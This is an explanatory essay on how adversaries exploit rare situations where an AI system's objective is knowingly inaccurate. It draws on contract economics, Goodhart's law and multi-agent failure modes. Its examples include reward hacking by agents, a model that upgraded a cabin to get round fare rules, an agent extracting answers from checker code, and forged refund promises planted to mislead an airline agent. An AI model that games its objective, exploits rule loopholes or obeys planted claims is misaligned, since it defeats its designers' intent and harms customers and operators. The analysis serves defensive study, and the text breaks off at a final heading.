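# How adversaries exploit the rare situations in which an AI system's objective was knowingly left inaccurate

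## What does it mean for an objective to be right in ordinary situations and wrong in rare ones?

Designers who build an AI system by machine learning can seldom compute exactly what they want the system to achieve, which is the *true goal*. They instead train it to maximise a score called the *objective*, which is either a written formula or something itself learned from data. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, an introduction from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the objective "only a simplified proxy". An objective can agree with the true goal in nearly every situation the system meets and disagree badly in a few that it hardly ever meets. Designers may know this and release the system anyway, reasoning that a mistake does no harm if nobody runs into it. That reasoning holds only while those situations stay rare, and an *adversary*,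 meaning a person or program that deliberately brings about situations in which the system does badly, has good reason to make them common.

### The parts of a learning system

An airline's customer-service agent is a convenient example, because language models now do this job in production (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026, *τ^τ-Bench*). The airline's true goal is something like treating passengers fairly and quickly, within the fare rules, at a tolerable cost, which nobody can compute. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents with a score that a computer can check. It compares the airline's database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state, the bookings as they should be. This score is mostly sensible, but some tasks ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on those an agent passes by doing nothing. *Establishing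 Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than an agent built on the language model GPT-4o.

When no formula is adequate, designers can train a *reward model*. People rate or compare a sample of conversations, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions for new conversations serve as the objective. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually another neural network, by which it chooses its next action, such as answering, issuing a refund, rebooking or passing the passenger to a human. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. Some systems also have a *value network*, which estimates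 how well things will go from a given state. For the airline, it would estimate partway through a conversation how well that conversation will end.

All these networks learn from examples. The *training distribution* is the mix of situations in those examples, including how common each one is, and the *coverage* of a kind of situation is how much of the data falls in it. Date changes and lost bags have heavy coverage, while a passenger who pastes in a forged promise of a refund, supposedly from another employee, has almost none. Hostile customers can be scarce even in artificial data, because language models that play the customer in tests tend to be too cooperative. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this "benevolence bias". Scarcity matters because, as Leike and colleagues note, learned models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs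 from their training distribution.

### Why a good average hides a bad corner

Suppose the airline has 100,000 rated conversations and 20 of them involve a forged promise. Ratings run from 0 to 1. If p is the share of forged-promise conversations, the reward model's average error is

(1 − p) × (error on ordinary conversations) + p × (error on forged promises).

Here p, the share of conversations that involve forgeries, is 0.0002. If a reward model has an error of 0.03 on ordinary conversations and judges forgeries perfectly, its average error is about 0.0300. If its error on every forgery is 1, the worst possible, the average is about 0.0302. Nobody reading the average could tell the two reward models apart. An average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p on forgeries, which here is 150 on a scale that stops at 1, so the average sets no limit on how wrong the model is about them. Training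 minimises a similar average, and getting those 20 conversations right would barely reduce it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable objective in a way that allows it to be wrong in rare situations. A score counts as a proxy for the true reward if the two correlate over the states and actions visited by a "base policy", meaning an ordinary way of behaving. In the paper's traffic simulation, the designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed, and the two go together under typical human driving. But the correlation weights each situation by how often the base policy reaches it, so the score and the true reward may differ by any amount in situations it reaches rarely or never. Laidlaw and colleagues reject earlier definitions, which capped the difference in every state, because no such cap exists in many realistic cases.

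Clean test results would give the airline good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones, which take far more tests to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes roughly 299 independent trials without a failure, because a system that fails in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 by the same standard takes about 300,000. Existing test sets are far smaller. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system passes all of them, the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 change by a factor of only 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence at all.

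### Chance, reward hacking and adversaries

A system can end up in one of these badly covered situations by chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A one-in-a-million situation comes up about a thousand times in a billion queries. Designers can try to estimate how often such chance encounters will happen. Jones and colleagues used 900 sampled queries to forecast the risk across 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their method assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

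The system's own optimisation can also lead it into the rare situations where its objective is wrong. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the objective while failing the true goal. A standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so disables its own vision. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that the reward model's training data barely represented, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. (This is one form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.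 The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its actual game score plummeted. Having less training data seems to make reward hacking worse, since in the experiments of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) it was more apparent when the reward model had trained on fewer examples.

The route that matters here involves an adversary who, unlike chance or optimisation, wants the system to fail and makes it a *victim*. Designers can't rely here on a failure rate estimated from chance encounters. Kaur remarks that a failure rate depends on the model together with the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling method. The rate therefore changes with who is asking, even when the model stays the same. Forged promises may turn up in one conversation in 5,000 among ordinary passengers and in every conversation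 that a fraudster starts.

There can be more than one way through the same gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report published with the model) describes a test of the model on the airline tasks of a successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark. The fare rules prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, but they let passengers move to a higher cabin, where flight changes were allowed. So the model upgraded the passenger and then changed the flight. In other conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one. No one had told it to look for a workaround. The model kept to the letter of the rules but defeated their purpose. This was not strictly reward hacking, because the benchmark's correct answer was a refusal and the workaround lost marks. It was not an attack either, but a passenger who heard of the trick could ask for it directly and tell others, and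 the frequency of such requests would then depend on how fast the news spread.

Car makers already treat deliberate attacks separately. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, including those from foreseeable driver misuse, weather and other road users. A different standard covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

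### What the designers knew

Exploited gaps also differ in what the designers knew beforehand. A gap was *located* if they could describe the kind of situation in which the objective goes wrong, *expected* if they were confident that some gaps existed but could not say where, and *unknown* if they did not suspect it. A *known gap* is one that the designers had located or expected and chose not to correct.

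Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) draw a similar distinction from contract law in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Contracts and reward functions both leave out contingencies, sometimes because the designers "did not (and perhaps could not) think of everything" and sometimes because they deliberately chose not to make the extra effort to "identify or code for" a contingency. Designers who choose not to code for a contingency have already identified it, whereas those who choose not to search for contingencies only expect that some exist. The road-vehicle standard divides hazardous scenarios more crudely, into known and unknown, but under it engineers also evaluate the remaining risk from the unknown ones, so it addresses gaps that they expect but cannot list.

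The airline's upgrade loophole shows how an unforeseen gap can become a known one. Whoever wrote the fare rules apparently did not foresee the loophole. Once Anthropic had described it, it was easy to close. Wording that spelled out the intent, to prevent any path to a modification, removed the behaviour. An airline that read this and kept the old wording, judging that a few free changes cost less than a rewrite, would be knowingly leaving the gap open.

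These states support different conclusions, so the cases that follow are sorted by them. When an adversary exploits an unknown gap, that is evidence that adversaries find things designers miss, but not that the designers misjudged a tradeoff, because they didn't know there was one to judge. Exploiting a located gap tests the designers' judgement that a specific situation was too rare to be worth fixing, while exploiting an expected gap tests a vaguer judgement. The best evidence of which state applied is what the designers wrote before the exploit, which is much more reliable than what they recall afterwards.

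### A wrong objective and a wrong estimate

So far the fault has mostly been in the objective, but a system can also fail when its objective is correct. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong formal objective, which would lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from a correct one that a system pursues badly because its data or model is inadequate. In the board game Go, the objective is correct because the rules settle exactly who has won a finished game, and winning is all the designers want from the program. But a program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks some way ahead and uses a value network to estimate its chances from the positions it reaches. That estimate can be badly off in positions that were very rare in its training games, and attackers have beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into such positions.

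Engineers of automated cars make a similar distinction. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes how the road-vehicle standard separates specification insufficiencies from performance insufficiencies. A highway pilot has a specification insufficiency if it cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign in its specification. A radar with too narrow a field of view has a performance insufficiency. The radar works on a straight road, but on a curve it detects a slower car ahead late, so the system brakes late and the cars collide. The parallel with objectives and estimates is loose, since radars and brakes are not learned models, but here too the fault is harmless until a particular kind of situation activates it.

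An adversary can search for errors in the same way whether the system relies on a reward model, which predicts what people would approve, or a value network, which predicts who will win. Both are learned functions, accurate where training data was plentiful and unreliable where it was sparse. Let V(s) be how good situation s really is, and V̂(s) the estimate the system acts on. The adversary needs a situation it can bring about in which V̂(s) differs enough from V(s) to change what the system does. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* warns that a learned reward can have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal in the world, and a value network can overrate a lost position in the same way.

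The difference between a wrong estimate and a wrong objective matters to designers because it determines what can expose the error. An uncertain Go position has an exact answer, which the program can approach by reading further ahead or find by playing the game out. If the objective is wrong, more computation only finds better ways to maximise the wrong score, so people have to look at the outcome to correct it. A reward model is both an estimate and an objective. It estimates people's judgements, and more ratings from the right situations would improve it. But it also serves as the objective for the policy trained against it, and nothing within that training can show that it is wrong.

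## Why would designers knowingly leave an objective inaccurate?

Designers usually leave a known gap open because they expect the burden of closing it to outweigh the harm from leaving it. Economists worked out this reasoning for contracts decades before anyone applied it to AI. Anyone writing a contract or an objective must decide how many situations to provide for, and each additional one takes more work.

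### The rule for leaving things out

A couple are hiring a photographer for their wedding. Should the contract cover a car accident on the way there? Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, uses this example to explain why real contracts omit so much. Agreeing on a clause might take 15 minutes, which the parties spend for certain, whereas the accident will probably never happen. If c is the cost of the clause, p the probability of the contingency and l the loss the parties would jointly suffer without the clause, they will tend to leave it out when

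p × l < c.

Say the 15 minutes are worth $20 and an accident with no clause would cost the parties $2,000. The clause is worth writing only if the chance of an accident is above 1 in 100. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not explicitly cover every condition that could arise, and by this argument the parties are often better off with an incomplete one.

The idea goes back to the 1980s. Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, argued that detailed provisions are often costly or impossible to write and that damages for breach can stand in for them. Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, modelled how the cost of contracting shapes the contracts that consumers and producers choose. A fuller version of the rule comes from Shavell (1981), in *On the Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach*. Slightly simplified, a clause is worth writing if

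cost of writing it < probability × (value with the best clause − value with no clause).

The best clause either requires the photographer to turn up regardless or excuses him. If it excuses him, the couple must also pay to check his story, which reduces the clause's value.

The last term, the value with no clause, is often high for contracts because courts, custom and renegotiation fill the gap fairly well. Suppose a buyer orders a desk worth $1,000 to him, and the contract has no clause about rising costs. If the seller must pay $1,000 in damages for failing to deliver, she will build the desk when it costs her less than $1,000 and pay the damages when it costs more. A detailed contract would have required her to build it in the same cases, so the parties lose little by not writing one.

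### Hart's objection

Oliver Hart, an economist at Harvard, doubts that rarity and drafting costs explain this much. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) points out that contracts often omit contingencies that are neither very unlikely nor hard to describe. Many contracts don't specify what happens if one side breaks them, though breach is not unusual. Few wage contracts adjust pay to the state of the industry, though doing so might prevent wasteful layoffs. Few contracts in 2020 had a pandemic clause. That omission is easier to excuse, but the pandemic should then have prompted a rush to add such clauses, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart know of no evidence that it did.

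One explanation for deliberately leaving a situation out of a contract is that a clause about it can cause disputes in other situations. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the parties have to renegotiate, and each may treat a different existing clause as the fair starting point. A party who gets less than he feels entitled to then does only what the contract requires.

This mechanism does not carry over to AI directly, because a reward model does not feel aggrieved. Something like its side effect does, since training on one kind of situation can change a system's behaviour in others. The objection matters more as a warning that a missing term is not proof of a deliberate choice. Suppose an airline's objective has no term for forged promises of a refund, even though a forged promise takes only one sentence to describe. The designers may have estimated p, l and c and found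 the term not worth having, or they may simply never have got round to estimating them.

### From contracts to objectives

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are, and they call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Unforeseen contingencies and contingencies that are too costly to deal with are only some of the reasons they list.

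Contracts also omit contingencies that a court cannot verify. In Shavell's example, a seller who was excused from performing when he had a stomach ache would claim to have one whenever he didn't want to perform, so the parties leave the excuse out. The economics therefore already accounts for someone who fakes a contingency. An airline has the same problem with a fee waiver for bereaved passengers if its agent cannot check who is bereaved. In AI, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the counterpart of an unverifiable term is a reward that nobody yet knows how to implement because the learning problem behind it is unsolved.

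Designers may also leave an objective inaccurate because they expect to know more later. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a matter open and plan to renegotiate, and AI developers similarly release a system and plan to revise its objective. Whether this is wise depends on what can go wrong before the revision.

Designers may have another reason to leave an objective inaccurate, even when making it accurate would take no extra money or effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this reason from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who studied jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will neglect creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car might deliberately reward speed less than they could, because a strong reward for speed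 would make the car less courteous to other drivers, and they have no reliable way to reward courtesy.

### What the rule means for a training budget

Most of the cost of extending a learned objective to another situation is the cost of data. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats the training of language models as an incomplete contract, because the reward function reflects human values only in the finite set of scenarios that designers or annotators provide. Annotation is expensive, so someone has to choose which prompts people will label.

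Suppose the airline wants 1,000 rated examples of forged promises, which turn up in one conversation in 5,000. Raters working through unfiltered conversations would have to read about 5 million. If the designers have located the gap, they can write 1,000 forgeries themselves and pay for only 1,000 ratings. They can't do this for a gap they only expect, because they don't know what to write and must first pay for a search. The rule can therefore lead designers to fix a located gap and leave an expected one that would do just as much damage.

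Simulation involves the same kind of choice. A policy or value network learns from the states that its simulated experience visits, and computing time spent on freak situations is not available for common ones. (The developers of the Go program KataGo have to divide its training games in this way.)

Giving rare examples more weight may also make a network slightly worse on ordinary inputs. An airline agent that has seen thousands of forgeries might start to doubt passengers whose promises are genuine. Correcting the airline's reward model on every forgery would reduce its average error by at most 0.0002. That gain would disappear if the correction also raised the error on ordinary conversations from 0.03 to just over 0.0302.

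That calculation counts every error as equally harmful. If an error on a forgery is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the correction would be worthwhile until it raised the airline's ordinary error to about 0.05. Designers who train a model to minimise its plain average error apply the economists' rule with l set to the same value for every situation, whether they mean to or not.

### Do implied terms fill the gaps?

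Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's remedy is, in effect, to improve what happens when no clause covers a situation. In an example they take from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function has no term for vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk round it, because human contracts contain *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that come from law and shared norms. The worker knows that if she breaks the vase, she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind.

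They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need something similar. A fixed list of norms would not work, since the right action varies too much between situations. For example, the vase matters little if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients. An AI would instead have to predict what its community would condemn and count that as a loss. They concede that fines and lost business seem hard to apply to an AI, but think an internal penalty resembling guilt has a natural analogue.

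Current agents are poor at inferring unwritten requirements, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of language model and controlling software on 48 tasks, sometimes making the restrictions vague or leaving them out. When it did, the agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance with the restrictions fell by 73 points. That drop may overstate the agents' failure, because they were scored on restrictions they had never seen and perhaps could not have guessed.

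*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making every unstated requirement discoverable. In its running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. Eight frontier models succeeded on 61% to 83% of such tasks with full instructions, but lost 53 to 67 percentage points when they had to discover the unstated requirements themselves. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend, helped a good deal but left them far short of their results with full instructions. In 21 of 100 audited failures, the agent had run a test that showed the violation but never made the edit to fix it.

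*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports that humans beat every model tested at working out what a user wanted from an underspecified request. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts that left out useful contingencies, then broke them when doing so benefited the agents. Prompting reduced the breaches, but often with a substantial loss of value, and the paper concludes that real institutional incentives will be necessary. These incentives are the outside penalties that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found hard to apply to AI.

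Human contracts also have courts to settle what a gap means. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a judge, often another model, that applies the developer's published specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time. The test questions came from a pool of over 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values, and twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these. Some of the cases the study examined involved principles that contradicted each other. Where OpenAI's own models disagreed most, all five broke the specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the scenarios were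 built to be difficult, but anyone looking for gaps could generate scenarios the same way.

Better judgement would narrow these shortfalls but would not fully protect against someone looking for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a designer and an AI whose goals may diverge, but not a third party who wants the AI to get things wrong. An agent has to infer implied terms from its surroundings, which a third party can tamper with. Someone who wants the vase broken can simply tell the robot that the boxes hold medical equipment. A forged promise of a refund works on the airline's agent because honouring a colleague's promise is a sensible implied term. A more literal agent, with no rule about colleagues' promises, might have refused.

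Contract law has ways to deter people from engineering a situation for profit. Courts can refuse to recognise a contract that someone made under duress, for instance, and Shavell notes that this discourages people from putting others in desperate positions. But it works by taking away the gains afterwards, so somebody has to notice what happened and find the person responsible. An airline can sometimes do that with a passenger whose name is on the ticket, but it is much harder with an anonymous attacker. Implied terms then have to work without the enforcement that supports them among people.

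### Objectives that omit a whole feature

So far the loss from a gap has been a fixed amount, l. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a loss that grows as the system optimises. The model describes the world by L attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing at once. The designers can include only some of these attributes in the objective. The system then keeps changing the world so that its objective approaches the highest possible value, and the designers know nothing else about how it will behave.

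In one example, a system recommends content for a feed. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the omitted two at about 6.4 each, for a true utility of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four may reach 5, where true utility peaks at 20. But the objective can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The objective has risen throughout, from 6 to 14.1, but true utility has ended at 14.1, below its starting value of 18.8.

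The damage stops there because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero in this version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be as large as you like under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

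Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the first condition. Each further unit of revenue adds less to what people value than the last, while the resources for it come from attributes that are growing scarce. When both conditions hold, every incomplete objective eventually leads to the loss, regardless of which attributes the designers picked or how the system optimises.

They also prove that some remedies work. If the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a true gain. But it must then avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective, each time including the attributes in which a small change would currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes matter strictly more than the rest, provided the system changes the world slowly enough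 for people to keep up. Combining the two remedies, with a different choice of attributes at each revision, leads to the best achievable state.

Revision alone also works only if the system is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only to gain as much as possible on the objective. Otherwise, the system might give up a great deal of well-being for very little revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that for people who must plan for this worst case, the best guarantee is a gain of exactly zero, from switching the system off at once. They call the result unsatisfying and move on to efficient systems. But a fraudster is happy for the airline to lose $500 so that its agent can score very slightly higher, and will look for conversations in which this happens.

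## What changes when an adversary can choose the situation?

The economists' rule for leaving a gap open depends on how likely the system is to meet it. Designers can usually estimate that probability from past records, because storms and ordinary customers don't look for a system's weak points. But an adversary who finds one and can bring about the rare situation controls how often it occurs, and past records may contain no sign of what they will decide.

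Computer security has long treated deliberate attacks as a separate problem from accidental failures. Schneier's (2001) *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts programs that must survive random faults with programs that must survive someone trying to make them fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". He calls the machine with random faults Murphy's computer and the machine with an enemy inside it Satan's computer, a name he borrows from Anderson and Roger Needham.

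### A rare gap under attack

Suppose a system handles a million interactions a year and meets a certain gap once in every 100,000. Each time, its owner loses $10,000. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $10,000 = $100,000 a year.

A repair would cost $500,000 a year, so the owner is right to leave the gap alone. Then an adversary finds a way to make $6,000 each time the system encounters the gap, at a cost of $1,000 each time. That $1,000 is the *steering cost*, the amount an adversary must spend to bring the victim into a chosen situation. If the adversary does this 200 times in a year, they make a profit of $1 million and the owner loses an extra $2 million, four times the price of the repair. The system is as accurate as before in any given situation, but it now encounters the gap about once in 4,800 interactions.

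Far fewer visits would have reversed the owner's decision. With n hostile visits a year, the repair saves $100,000 + $10,000 × n, which exceeds its cost when n is above 40.

Let g be the adversary's gain from each visit to the gap and k the cost of steering the system there. An adversary who only wants money will do so whenever g > k, so in this example the gap is safe again once k exceeds $6,000. This threshold doesn't depend on the original probability of 1 in 100,000 or on the owner's loss. Even a naturally rare situation becomes common when steering the system into it costs less than the adversary gains.

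Some complications work in the owner's favour. If an attempt succeeds only with probability q, the adversary needs q × g > k, so an attempt that costs $1,000 is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 1 in 6. The adversary also has to find the gap, though 200 visits at a profit of $5,000 each would repay a search costing up to $1 million. k may also rise with each visit as the owner grows suspicious. The adversary then stops when the next visit would cost $6,000. If that happens within 40 visits, the owner can still tolerate the gap.

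The threshold no longer holds if the adversary wants to do harm rather than make a profit. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* measures sabotage of blockchain systems by the *griefing factor*, the harm to the victim divided by the attacker's cost. A saboteur who gains nothing and pays $1,000 to cost the owner $10,000 has a griefing factor of 10. The measure is useful mainly because a designer can calculate it without knowing the attacker's motive. But it doesn't show when attacks will stop, which depends on the saboteur's budget and how much they will pay for a given amount of harm. At a steering cost of $6,000, where a thief would give up, a saboteur with $1 million could still afford 166 visits and cost the owner $1.66 million. Limiting them to 40 visits would require a steering cost of $25,000, two and a half times what the owner loses per visit.

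### The attacker's information

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the comparison of gain and cost as a formal game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" who has seen the rule may change his data, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Rejection is worth −1 to him and acceptance +1, so he changes his data only if it costs less than 2. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts admitting pupils on that basis. Parents can then fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This benefit-minus-cost model is still standard, although *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proposes a behaviourally more realistic version.

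Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to find a way round it. Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust solution, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. A customer-service agent that anyone can talk to is easy to study this way.

The adversary may also know things about the gap that the system's designers do not. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, as one might for an earthquake. In one example, a terrorist can attempt attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce that toll to 100,000 for one of the two attacks, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the terrorist's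 better choice, so the formula favors defending only against B.

But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B would work. He will then choose B if it would, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise switch to A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but they did not account for the terrorist's research.

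An estimate of how likely an attack is can also become wrong because the attacker knows it. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who knows how the defender's experts have ranked five attacks by likelihood. He avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. The attacks that the experts rated most likely then have a probability of zero. Designers who rank situations by frequency and train on the common ones have a similar problem, since anyone who can guess their ranking knows which situations have little training data.

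Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) work out in *Nature plays with dice* how a defender should divide a limited budget between sites. The best policy in their model is to concentrate spending where it has the highest impact if the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Training an AI model to minimise its average error is much closer to the policy for chance.

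### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when somebody starts using it to control things. People now apply *Goodhart's law* to almost any measure that goes bad when somebody relies on it, which covers several different mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and illustrated them all with basketball, where height goes with ability:

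- **Regressional.** A coach who picks the tallest candidates will get good players, but not as good as their heights suggest, because height is only a noisy guide.
- **Causal.** Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball. The correlation is real, but the intervention does nothing.
- **Extremal.** The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.
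- **Adversarial.** Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The extremal variant is the closest to a rare gap. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide it into two types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but the designers have learned a simplified version of it. Suppose the true value of an option is x − 0.01x², and the designers have only seen cases where x is at most 5. The squared term subtracts at most 0.25 in that range, so they ignore it and score each option as x. At x = 100, the score is 100 but the true value is 0. In a *change in regime*, the relationship changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above its design limit, so a formula that accurately links its readings to damage in normal winds fails in a gale.

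*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that extremal failures often come with little or no warning, because weak optimisation may never reach the region where the measure breaks down. It compares choosing at random to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is nearly always safe. Optimising as hard as possible may amount to selecting from only the bad apples. An adversary can directly present the system with a situation in which the measure fails.

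Manheim and Garrabrant classify a collapse as adversarial when it is caused by an agent whose goals differ from those of the "regulator" relying on the measure. In what they call *adversarial misalignment*, the agent acts on its own initiative, knowing how the regulator will later choose. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

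An adversary can exploit any of the other mechanisms. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that extremal errors are especially convenient, since manipulating a few worlds in which the measure takes extreme values is easier than manipulating all of them. A fraudster needs only one kind of conversation in which an airline's reward model is badly wrong, and doesn't have to corrupt the model on date changes and lost bags. Testing may not reveal the problem, because adversaries won't want to start manipulating until the test is over, as *Embedded Agency* notes.

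*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that it refers to agents, while at least the regressional and extremal variants are statistical. The objection has some merit, because the term also covers systems that exploit their own objectives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used it that way when it judged the models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the label to an agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work and extracts the expected answers. That case involves no outsider, and nobody has to steer the system into a situation where its objective is inaccurate.

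*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes research on reward hacking as showing that the gap between a measure and true quality is a property of the measure, "not the optimizer's intent". That seems right about how wrong the measure is in a given situation, but intent can determine how often that situation arises.

### Five ways for several agents to cause a failure

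Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the classification to systems with several agents. He is interested in cases where an agent that can do well in some scenarios ends up harming its own interests because of what other agents do. He lists five kinds:

| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a region where somebody's measure fails, without at least one of them anticipating it |
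| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for instance by bidding up a resource they all need |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent selects situations that the victim's model handles badly |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent feeds the victim false evidence, or hides true evidence from it |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the computer the victim runs on and alters its rewards, data or outputs |

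Accidental steering can happen without ill will. In Manheim's simplest model, the measure stops tracking the goal past a threshold that the agents can cross together but none can cross alone. Suppose three fishing fleets each take 40 tonnes from connected waters, where the stock collapses if the total catch exceeds 100. (The fishing example is Manheim's, but the numbers are not.) Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, since fleets that knew the exact threshold might still overfish, each hoping the others would hold back. In his other, clearer example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

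If thousands of passengers' software assistants all tried to rebook at once after a storm, they could accidentally steer an airline's agent into conversations unlike any in its training data. Designers could prepare for this accidental steering by simulating crowds. The crowd isn't aiming at a particular weakness, so it won't look for another if the designers fix one. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent uses a model of the victim to choose the situation. It will keep returning to a gap it benefits from, and when the designers close that gap, it has a reason to search for the next.

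The boundaries between the modes are less clear than the list suggests. A forged promise of a refund is false evidence, as in spoofing, but the fraudster gives it to a system that has already been trained, whereas Manheim's definition of spoofing mentions the training data. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he hoped the five modes were exhaustive and did not overlap but was "not sure either is true". The draft classed exploiting quirks in a victim's goal function as goal co-option, but the published paper moved it to adversarial optimisation, for which Manheim gives two formal models.

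### Goal poisoning

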